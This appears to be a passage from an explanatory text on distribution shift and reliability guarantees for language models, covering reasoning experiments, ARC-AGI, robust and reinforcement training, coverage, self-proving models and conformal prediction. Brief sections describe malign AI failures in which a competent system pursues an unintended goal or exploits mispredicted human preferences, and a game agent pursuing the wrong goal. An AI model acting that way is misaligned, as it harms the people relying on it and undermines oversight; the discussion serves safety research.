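Researchers can avoid these doubts by training a model from scratch on data they generate themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A prompt specifies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

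The models were right 100 per cent of the time on the combinations they had trained on. After training on rotate–rotate, rotate–move and move–rotate, they were right 0.01 per cent of the time on move–move. They still wrote the intermediate string correctly in every case, and almost all the errors were in the final answer.

Leaked answers can't explain these errors, and move–move is no harder than the other combinations. But the design has a weakness, because a first move is always followed by a rotation in the training data. A model can therefore reach the minimum loss by learning to rotate after any first move and ignoring the second instruction, which would produce exactly these errors. As in the artificial grammar that Reizinger and colleagues used, more than one rule fits the data, and the loss doesn't favour the one the researchers intended. Training on only two operations also did little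 to teach the models that instructions can combine freely. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, where a pretrained model was trained on a wider range of operations, an operation learned in isolation usually still worked inside long chains.

Other results from Zhao and colleagues fit the same interpretation. Models trained only on rotate–move and tested on move–rotate got every final answer right but the intermediate string wrong, because they applied the steps in the order used in training and the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make four.

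Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They found similar trends in models of every size they tested and in two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, after fine-tuning them on the same kind of data. But a larger model with the same narrow training data is not comparable to a commercial model, whose training data are far more varied. The researchers acknowledge that their strings lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody can fully estimate the shift for commercial models because their training data are secret.

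The paper also gives a theorem, a looser version of the total variation bound with an added term for the finite number of training examples. The experiments do not test it. In the move–move experiment, the training and test prompts do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any loss. The added term is also too small for a trained model, because it assumes the model was chosen before the data were drawn. A model fitted to the data needs a larger term that accounts for the size of the model class.

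Perhaps the most informative result is how few examples it took to repair the failing models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on data that included the missing combination, and the models generally learned it quickly when it made up just 0.015% of the data. The improvement still came from training on the task.

### Tasks built to be new

The ARC-AGI tests take the opposite approach and are designed to give commercial models tasks unlike anything in their training. The first two versions used puzzles with coloured grids. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 per cent on the first version and 68.8 per cent on the second, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96.0 and 84.6. Entrants to a contest with strict limits on computing power reached only 24 per cent on the second version. The gap between versions is therefore smaller for systems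 with more resources, but it partly reflects difficulty, because the second version was designed to be harder.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by the organisers, describes plans for hundreds of never-before-seen environments that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a player needs to complete each level with a human baseline. A model that finishes a game in far more actions than the baseline therefore gets little credit, so its score is not the share of games it can finish.

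*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the gap between people and AI systems was eight times as large on ARC-AGI-3 as on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison predates ARC-AGI-3's full release in March 2026, so it does not cover later models.

The larger gap suggests that a high score on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. It can't be attributed to rarity alone, because the games also require exploration and memory, and the score penalises wasted moves. Gains on such a test are also hard to interpret, because developers know the format and can build as many similar games as they like for training. The survey suggests that gains on the earlier versions may have come mostly from synthetic data, but developers don't disclose enough about their training to check this. A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore mean that models had become better at unfamiliar games, or that newer models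 had trained on similar games, so that a test once outside the support of D was now inside it.

### Why these results cannot check the bounds

A bound on the error after a shift is a theorem, so no test result can refute it. Measuring how tight the bound is requires the density ratios as well as the errors. Test results alone give only a lower limit on the size of the shift. For example, GPT-4's error rate on reversing words was 3 per cent when the answer was likely and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, so the total variation distance between the two sets of prompts must be at least 0.44. This limit adds no information, because the two sets don't overlap and the distance is therefore 1.

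The ciphers are a rare case where someone has counted how often the different shifts occur. Suppose training contains 100 prompts with a shift of 13 for each prompt with a shift of 12, and users ask for both equally often. The density ratio for a shift of 12 is then 50.5. A model that always decodes the common shift correctly and never the rare one has an error rate of just under 1 per cent in training and 50 per cent in use, the maximum the density-ratio bound allows. GPT-4 likewise failed on the rarer shift, 12.

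By contrast, the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment quickly learned the missing combination once it was added to the fine-tuning data. If the combination made up 0.015 per cent of that data, a test consisting only of that combination has a density ratio of about 6,700. The bound would then permit complete failure on the test even if the average error in fine-tuning were as low as 0.015 per cent. The same density ratio can therefore go with very different errors, depending on how much the rare inputs have in common with the rest.

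The change in average error depends on the covariance between the density ratio and the error, and the tests give some information about the sign of that covariance. Models had higher error on the rarer versions of ciphers and Pig Latin, while GPT-4o's error on renumbered maths problems changed by close to zero. But researchers chose these inputs because they expected models to do badly on them, and nobody knows what share of real use they make up.

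A company could estimate its model's average error in use by drawing 1,000 of its users' prompts at random and having experts grade the answers. If 20 were wrong, the error rate would be about 2 per cent, give or take 0.9 percentage points, and the company would need neither a density ratio nor a bound. The estimate would hold as long as people kept asking the same mix of questions and the right answers stayed the same. But it would still be an average over all prompts. A disease that comes up in one prompt in a thousand would appear about once in the sample, and one graded answer is almost no evidence of how well the model answers questions about that disease.

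## Training that changes which inputs the average covers

Next-token prediction is the first stage in training a current chatbot. The later stages change what training guarantees, but each still optimises an average, and the guarantee depends on which inputs that average covers.

| Method | Source of the prompts | Source of the responses | What training averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token pretraining | Corpus | Corpus | Log loss |
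| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen set | People or another model | Log loss |
| Distributionally robust training | Corpus, in the worst mix of topics | Corpus | Excess loss |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Chosen set | The model itself | Reward |
| On-policy distillation | Chosen set | The model itself | Divergence from a teacher model |

### Training for the worst mix of topics

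A developer who doesn't know what people will ask can train for the worst case among many possible deployment distributions. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation. The developer picks a set of distributions and looks for the model p with the lowest value of

maximum over all Q in the set of (average loss of p under Q)

The guarantee is immediate. If the actual deployment distribution belongs to the set, the average loss in deployment is at most this maximum.

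The simplest set contains every Q under which no text is more than 1/α times as likely as under D, which is the density-ratio condition with C = 1/α. The worst Q in the set puts all its weight on the hardest fraction α of the text, and the average loss there is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Suppose that α is 0.1, and that one model has an excess loss of 0.2 nats on a tenth of the text and none elsewhere, while another has 0.03 nats everywhere. The first model is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average, because its average excess loss is only 0.02 nats. Robust training minimizes the loss on the worst tenth instead, so it favors the second model, whose excess loss there is 0.03 nats rather than 0.2.

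*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measures how adding news to the training text affects a model's perplexity on Yelp reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, or an average log loss of 3.47 nats per word (perplexity is e raised to this loss). When news made up 90 per cent of the training text, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, or 3.76 nats, although the number of reviews was the same. Part of the rise may come from the fixed number of training steps, since the second model spent only about a tenth of them on reviews.

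Plain CVaR made perplexity much worse, raising it above 80. It makes the model concentrate on the hardest fifth of all sentences, including garbled ones that would never make up a real user's whole text.

The entropy of the text causes a second problem. In ordinary training the entropy is a constant, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss, but here it affects which topic counts as the worst. Suppose news has an entropy of 4 nats per word and an excess loss of 0.1, while reviews have an entropy of 3 and an excess loss of 0.5. The log loss is 4.1 on news and 3.5 on reviews, so training would concentrate on news, where the model has little left to learn.

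Oren and colleagues fixed both faults. They automatically grouped the sentences into ten topics and let Q vary only the topics' proportions, so the worst case could no longer consist of individually chosen bad sentences. They also used a simple bigram model to estimate each topic's entropy, and subtracted the estimate. The estimate can be too high, as long as the excess is about the same for every topic.

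During training, the algorithm keeps a running average of this corrected loss for each topic. It then gives the worst topics as much weight as the set allows. If three topics make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the text, in order from worst to best, and α is 0.2, the first can have at most five times its usual share. It gets a weight of 0.5, the second gets the other 0.5, and the third gets none. (In practice, Oren and colleagues kept a small minimum weight for every topic.)

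When Yelp reviews made up 10 per cent of the training text, the method lowered perplexity on them by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text. The guarantee doesn't cover the hotel reviews or, strictly speaking, the Yelp reviews. Training was unstable for small α, so Oren and colleagues used 0.2 whenever reviews made up less than a fifth of the text. With that value, the guarantee covers density ratios only up to 5, but a test made up only of Yelp reviews has a ratio of 10.

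But the model did worse on common news sentences than one trained in the ordinary way. The loss within each topic is also still an average. If a tropical disease is a small part of a topic about health, robust training can bring the topic's average loss down to an acceptable level while the model remains wrong about the disease.

### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model receives a prompt from a fixed set and writes several answers. A program checks each one, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Training usually also penalizes moving far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

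Every context after the prompt is now the model's own text, so the shift from real to generated contexts disappears. The guarantee also becomes simpler, because success is measured on whole answers instead of inferred from errors on single tokens. If the reward is 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, the average reward is the share of answers that pass, though an answer can pass without being correct. A model that scores 98 per cent on fresh prompts from the same source fails on 2 per cent of them, with no factor of H, whether its answers run to 100 tokens or 10,000.

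Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its next-token distribution at each position, much as the expert does in DAgger. The chain rule applies here too, so a small divergence per token limits how far the student's whole answers can differ from the teacher's. Unlike the excess loss on human text, this divergence can be measured, because both distributions are known, but it doesn't measure whether the teacher is right.

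On-policy training averages over the student's own text, so it puts a fairly mild penalty on a student that loses good answers. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the student always gives the first. Averaged over the student's answers, the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaged over the teacher's answers, the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is infinite, because the student never produces the second answer.

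*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where on-policy training improves the distribution. The task is to find whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity). Most training examples give only the answer, but a proportion s first give the running parity after each bit. A transformer learns the long version quickly, but with 50 bits it can only guess on the short version, which requires the whole calculation in one step.

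After pretraining, the model writes long answers in the same proportion of cases, s, as its data. If s is 0.25 and software samples the answers, the accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent. If the software always picks the most probable token, the accuracy is 50 per cent, because the model always stops at a short guess. The most probable first token is a copy of the first bit, since every long answer and half of the short guesses begin that way. Given that token, continuing has a weight of s and stopping has a weight of (1 − s)/2. Under this rule, the model therefore continues only if s is above 1/3, which is close to the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments.

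Suppose the model now generates answers and is trained only on the correct ones. All the long answers are kept, but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double. One round raises s from 25 to 40 per cent, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 per cent, s takes six rounds to pass it. In the experiments with 50 bits and s at 0.25, the model was still guessing after almost 13 million pretraining sequences, and a short period of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. But if long answers become exponentially rarer as the number of bits grows, the model practically never produces one to reinforce.

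### The coverage profile

How rare can a good answer be? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a measure that suits this question better than the average loss. Let p*(y|x) and p(y|x) now be the probabilities of a whole response y to a prompt x. The coverage profile at level N is

Cov(N) = probability that p*(y|x) ≥ N × p(y|x)

where x comes from the distribution of prompts and y from the data. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is good.

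The KL divergence is the average of ln r, where r is the ratio p*/p. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same quantity, and the average limits the tail:

Cov(N) ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N above e

The bound follows from applying Markov's inequality to the expression ln r − 1 + 1/r. This expression is never negative, and its average over the data is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/r is at most 1. It also increases with r once r is above 1, so wherever r is at least N, it is more than ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e).

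With a KL divergence of 1 nat and N = 1,000, the limit is 1/5.91, or about 0.17, so at most 17 per cent of the data's responses are at least a thousand times rarer under the model than in the data.

This KL divergence is for whole responses, so it usually grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound for a 1,000-token response exceeds 1 at N = 1,000. N would have to be about 10²⁶ to bring it back to 0.17. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight for some pairs of distributions, so the formula can't be improved much.

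Trained models can do much better than that, because a few responses may account for most of the divergence. Suppose a response has a true probability of 0.001 and the training data contain 500 examples. There is a 61 per cent chance that the response never appears. If it doesn't, the maximum likelihood estimate of its probability is zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every N.

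Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the general case. If the model class contains the true distribution, the bound on the coverage profile after next-token training does not depend explicitly on response length or the largest density ratio. When a model gives a training example a probability N times too low, its log loss on that example is ln N nats higher than the true distribution's. A model with many such examples therefore has a higher training loss than the true distribution, so training does not select it. The result is closely related to the length-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues, and both weaken under misspecification, where coverage can be much worse than that of the best model in the class.

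### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

Coverage matters because of best-of-N sampling, in which software draws N answers to a prompt and a checker picks the best. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a single draw will almost certainly miss it, but 4,600 draws will include it 99 per cent of the time.

With enough draws, good coverage is sufficient for the average reward to come close to that of the data distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that if the coverage profile Cov(M) is at most ½, then 2M ln(1/δ) draws are enough to keep the shortfall to at most Cov(M) + δ. With M = 1,000, Cov(M) = 0.17 and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 draws keep the shortfall to at most 0.18.

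Good coverage is also necessary, at least for some tasks. Suppose a checker accepts only responses that are at least 2N times rarer under the model than in the data. The probability that N draws from the model include an accepted response is at most half the probability that a single draw from the data is accepted, so the shortfall is at least ½ Cov(2N). Few real checkers put the model at such a disadvantage. A model may give almost no probability to a particular written solution and still reach the same final number by another route, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of answers can be better than coverage of whole responses.

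The average loss can improve while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through networks, where 90 per cent of the prompts called for one rule and 10 per cent for the opposite rule. The model could not learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In a simplified version there are just two possible paths:

| Model's probabilities for the majority and minority path | Average log loss | Cov(5) | Success with best of 5 |
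|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 96.9% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 nats | 0.1 | 94.1% |

The second model predicts better, but it makes the minority path ten times too rare. In the real experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did. Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment does not show how common it is in ordinary training.

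Nobody can compute the coverage profile for human text, because it depends on p*, just as ε does. The usual substitute is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

### Reinforcement learning without coverage

If none of the model's answers earns a reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for writing a specific film quotation. They applied reinforcement learning to each model both as it was and after fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the quotation.

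| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

One would expect this pattern from the arithmetic. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 3.52 per cent of the time gets at least one reward in 44 per cent of cases, and a model that succeeds 0.31 per cent of the time does so in 5 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 0.48 to 10 per cent looks more like slow progress than the complete failure that Clay and colleagues describe.

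They also used one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on it from 3.9 per cent to 10.2 per cent, or to 92.2 per cent when the reward gave partial credit for intermediate results. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model hardly ever shows, provided that the reward is detailed enough. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Partial credit worked from a starting rate of 3.9 per cent, but when they first suppressed the right answer to 0 per cent, the model never reached it, although it earned more partial credit as training went on. Partial credit seems to reduce the coverage that training needs, but one quotation and one problem can't establish by how much, especially since a starting rate of 3.5 per cent was enough for the quotation and 3.9 per cent was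 too little for the problem without partial credit.

### Keeping coverage during training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning and can reduce the coverage that reinforcement learning needs. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small change to fine-tuning. The method records the loss on every training response at the start, and at each step it drops the responses whose loss has fallen most since then and trains on the rest. The average therefore gives more weight to responses that the model has not yet learned. Like the topic method of Oren and colleagues, this method compares each loss with a baseline rather than with zero.

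On OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the change raised pass@16 from 15.2 to 18.3 per cent on AIME problems and from 74.7 to 78.8 per cent on MBPP+, a programming test. The largest gain on any programming test was 16.8 points, but the model did not improve on a third set of mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 53.0 to 51.4 per cent on MBPP+. After reinforcement learning, the models that had started with better coverage were up to 3.9 points more accurate on a single attempt.

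Reinforcement learning can also destroy coverage by itself. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.17 to the best answer (reward 1), 0.70 to a decent answer (reward 0.9), and 0.13 to a useless answer (reward 0). The average reward is 0.80. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, changes each answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034 for the best answer and 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises so much more that, once the probabilities again sum to 1, the best answer is slightly less likely than before, even though the average reward has gone up.

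In this example the loss is tiny and reverses once the useless answer is rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* where the loss is very large. The original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal answer. During training the reward rises steadily, but the number of attempts climbs to a level exponential in 1/√ε, where ε here is the permitted shortfall in reward, before falling. They call this coverage collapse. A penalty for diverging from the original model does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to stop the collapse. Repeatedly resetting the penalty to measure divergence from the latest version of the model does prevent it in the settings they analyse.

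The proof of the collapse covers one prompt and an artificial set of answers, and it assumes exact gradients. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse in real training as well, which is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how often it happens.

### The prompts are still a sample

On-policy training replaces the contexts after the prompt, but somebody still has to choose the prompts, and that choice has large effects. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards, which carry no useful signal. With 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy on the school problems of GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while scores on general knowledge and on following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. The experiment is an extreme case and measures damage rather than learning, but it shows that training on a narrow set of prompts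 can leave behaviour elsewhere nearly unchanged.

The theory of coverage also assumes that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining, later training and use. Chen and colleagues note that without this assumption, the theory needs an extra coefficient for the shift. The earlier bounds then apply with the training prompts in place of D. A model that succeeds on 99.9 per cent of the training prompts could still fail on every question about a tropical disease, if those questions make up 1 in 1,000 of the prompts.

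Training on more prompts about the disease would probably help, and robust training could treat the disease as its own topic. The guarantee would then cover the average question about the disease, but the model could still fail on a particular patient's question. Extending the guarantee to every question this way would require treating each question as its own topic, which is the plain form of robust training that Oren and colleagues found unworkable for text.

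## Guarantees for single inputs, and when they are needed

A patient who asks about a rare disease wants that answer to be right, but a low average error doesn't guarantee it. Many uses don't need such a guarantee. Suppose an assistant fails once in a million queries and receives a billion queries a day, so it fails 1,000 times a day. If each failure is a wrong birthday that wastes five minutes, the total is about 83 hours a day across a billion answers, which is tolerable. But even one failure is unacceptable if it is a lethal instruction that someone follows.

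An average guarantee is enough when the harm from a single failure has a modest upper bound, because the expected harm per query is then at most the failure rate times that bound. If a failure could be an irreversible disaster, even a tiny rate matters. If one query in a trillion causes a disaster on average, a billion queries a day give a 31 per cent chance of at least one disaster within a year.

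Ordinary testing can't detect a rate that low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below r, a tester needs about 3/r random queries without a failure. That is 3 million queries for a rate of one in a million, and 3 trillion for one in a trillion. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model shows some behaviour on prompts like those in real use, but it too loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

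### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful AI systems. He reasoned that a system that can quickly cause irreversible damage must not have even a small probability of failing too badly, including on unfamiliar inputs.

Christiano hopes to rule out only malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. These occur when a system meets a new situation, doesn't know how to handle it and does something useless or erratic. He concedes that the line between the two is not always sharp. If a system searches for the plan that people would like best, but predicts their preferences slightly wrongly, it may find a plan that exploits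 the mistake. Benign failures can also be disastrous if the system controls something dangerous.

Christiano later described low-stakes situations, in which a guarantee of average correctness is enough. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so that only behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep collecting the inputs that occur and retraining on them, and the errors made in the meantime do little harm by assumption. After an election, for example, a chatbot names the old prime minister until it is next retrained and the new one from then on. This works for both covariate shift and concept shift, provided that somebody supplies accurate feedback.

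His formal version compares the system with an ideal one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before new data affect the system. The aim is a total shortfall of at most the order of

ρ × k × √T

The total grows more slowly than T, so the shortfall per decision shrinks. If ρ is one unit and k is 1,000, then, ignoring constant factors, the limit over 100 million decisions is 10 million units, or 10 per cent of the maximum at stake. Over 10 billion decisions, it is 1 per cent. But if one decision can do as much damage as 100 million ordinary ones, ρ is 100 million times larger and the limit exceeds everything at stake.

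Standard theory proves a limit of this kind for convex losses, where any downhill path leads to the minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly based on experiments, though he has no proof. He also doesn't claim that a low-stakes world would be safe. Thousands of small decisions could add up to great harm if the people giving feedback didn't understand where those decisions were leading.

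### The objection that nothing can hold for every input

The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning imply that no method predicts well in every possible world. Training data alone don't determine the answer to an unseen input, as with the odd and even points of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, so nobody can guarantee correct predictions on every input without further assumptions. Choosing the method with the least bad worst case doesn't help much, because that worst case may still be unacceptable.

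One reply is to require low regret instead. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and the loss of the best fixed model in some class, chosen in hindsight. A learner that gives heads and tails equal probability has no regret on fair coin tosses, even though nobody can predict them. Some methods keep regret low on any sequence of inputs, and Christiano's formula rests on this kind of result. But regret adds up losses over time, so it suits only low-stakes settings.

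A second reply is that avoiding disaster is easier than being right. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is useless, but it never gives a lethal instruction. The impossibility result concerns accuracy, so it does not rule out a model that is often useful and falls back on a harmless output when uncertain. This reply fails when no output is harmless. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that blocking a system's action in an emergency can be catastrophic.

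A cautious system also has to recognise when it should be unsure. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut accepts that such shifts are inevitable and proposes training systems to notice them and ask for help.

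His group's results show how hard it is for an agent to notice unfamiliar inputs. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to an expert. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. As Plaut points out, this rule relies on the wrong goal being harmless and would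 be too slow if reaching the wall did damage.

A third response is to check each answer instead of trying to guarantee it in advance. For example, if a model factors a large number, we can multiply the factors to see whether they give that number, even though we couldn't guarantee beforehand that they would.

### Answers that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), a later version of which appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. They begin with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but Bob can't tell from that score whether 42 is right.

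In their scheme, the model gives an answer and then has to prove it to a verifier, a fast program that people write for one kind of question. The verifier may send the model several queries before it accepts or rejects. Such an exchange is an interactive proof, a concept from the 1980s, and it has two defining properties:

- **Completeness:** some prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer to every question.
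- **Soundness:** for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can get the verifier to accept with a probability above s, however much computing power it has and even if it knows the verifier's code.

Neither property depends on the distribution of inputs, but the model's success rate does. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if, for a question drawn at random from a stated distribution, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. The verifier accepts wrong answers on at most a fraction s of questions, so the model is right at least β − s of the time.

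If covariate shift means that users ask unfamiliar questions, the model may fail to prove more of its answers, and β no longer applies. Soundness still holds, so the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s for each question. In the worst case, the verifier rejects everything and users get no answers. The system becomes less useful, but the answers it accepts are no less trustworthy, at least when s is zero.

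When s is above zero, most accepted answers can be wrong even if s is low. Suppose that s is 0.01 and that, on some hard question, the model finds and proves the right answer only once in 1,000 attempts. The verifier could then accept wrong answers in almost 10 of every 1,000 attempts, so about 91 per cent of accepted answers could be wrong. Requiring the verifier to accept five times in a row, with fresh random choices each time, lowers the maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. A right answer with a valid proof still passes, so at most about one in 10 million accepted answers would then be wrong.

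### The experiment with common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested the scheme on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 36 and 84, it is 12. The model proves this by giving two further integers, −2 and 1, for which

(−2) × 36 + 1 × 84 = 12

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 12 divides both numbers. Together, these checks prove that 12 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 36 and 84 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12. Bézout's theorem guarantees that integers passing both checks always exist for the right answer. No integers make a wrong answer pass both checks, so s is exactly zero.

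The models were small transformers with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
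| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second row comes from Transcript Learning, where the training text contains proofs that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts one of its own proofs. This improved the result but was slow, taking four million training steps compared with 100,000 for the other methods with proofs. It also has the coverage problem, because the model must already produce some valid proofs. The best model's training text included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual procedure for finding common divisors. Models of this kind did more than copy those steps, since they proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm could finish in the number of steps they had been shown.

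The best model gave the right answer 98.6 per cent of the time but proved it only 96.0 per cent of the time. A user who accepts only proved answers therefore loses 2.6 right answers in every 100, but never accepts any of the 1.4 wrong ones. With the model in the second row, the user loses 38.5 right answers in every 100.

The larger difficulty is the verifier, which someone has to write for the task and prove sound. So far, each task also needs its own trained model. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the prover may need an impossible amount of computation. Amit and colleagues point out that models that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics, already fit their definition. Most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't fit it. No program can derive a stranger's birthday, and a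 verifier that looked it up in a register would make the model unnecessary. Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice that a verifier could check it against. A model could judge the advice instead, but its error rate would again be an average over the inputs used to test it.

### Conformal prediction

Where no verifier exists, conformal prediction provides a weaker, statistical guarantee. It uses a set of examples with known answers to attach an error rate to any model's output, without assumptions about how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to long answers from language models. Their method deletes doubtful claims until the remaining ones are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

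Suppose that a developer has 99 answers in which experts have marked each claim as true or false. A scoring program also rates the model's confidence in each claim. The method has three steps:

1. For each of the 99 answers, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim when all claims scoring below it are deleted.
2. Sort the 99 cut-offs and take the 90th smallest.
3. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this number.

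The new answer also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the other 99, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the model or the scoring program is poor, but the filter then deletes more.

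This guarantee is called marginal coverage because the 90 per cent is an average over prompts. The filter can still fail on every question about a rare disease. The patient wants conditional coverage, which would require a 90 per cent success rate for each prompt separately.

### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible

Without assumptions about the distribution, a method can achieve conditional coverage only by giving useless answers. To see why, suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a trillion. The chance that it appears in a set of 10,000 marked examples is at most one in 100 million. Suppose also that two possible worlds differ only in whether the claims in the answer to this prompt are all true or all false.

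In the second world, the filter must return an empty answer at least 90 per cent of the time, since any claim it keeps is false. But its examples almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so it must also return an empty answer about 90 per cent of the time in the first, where every claim it deletes is true. The same holds for every rare prompt, and nearly every long prompt is rare. The argument resembles the one about odd and even points, except that the filter can always meet its guarantee by returning an empty answer, an option the earlier learner did not have.

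### Validity over a chosen class of shifts

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, look for a guarantee between the two. Let V be 1 if the filtered answer is free of false claims and 0 if it isn't, and let α be the permitted error rate, say 0.1. Conditional coverage is equivalent to the statement that

average of f(x) × [V − (1 − α)] = 0

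for every function f of the input x. Marginal coverage requires this only for constant functions. Cherian and colleagues let the developer choose a class of functions in between and guarantee the equation for all of them.

The equation gives a guarantee under covariate shift. Suppose f is never negative, and new prompts come from a distribution Q whose density ratio to the original distribution is f(x) divided by its average. Dividing the equation by that average turns it into an average over Q, so the filter succeeds with probability 1 − α under Q. The guarantee therefore holds for every covariate shift whose density ratio belongs to the chosen class, and the developer doesn't need to know which of these shifts will occur.

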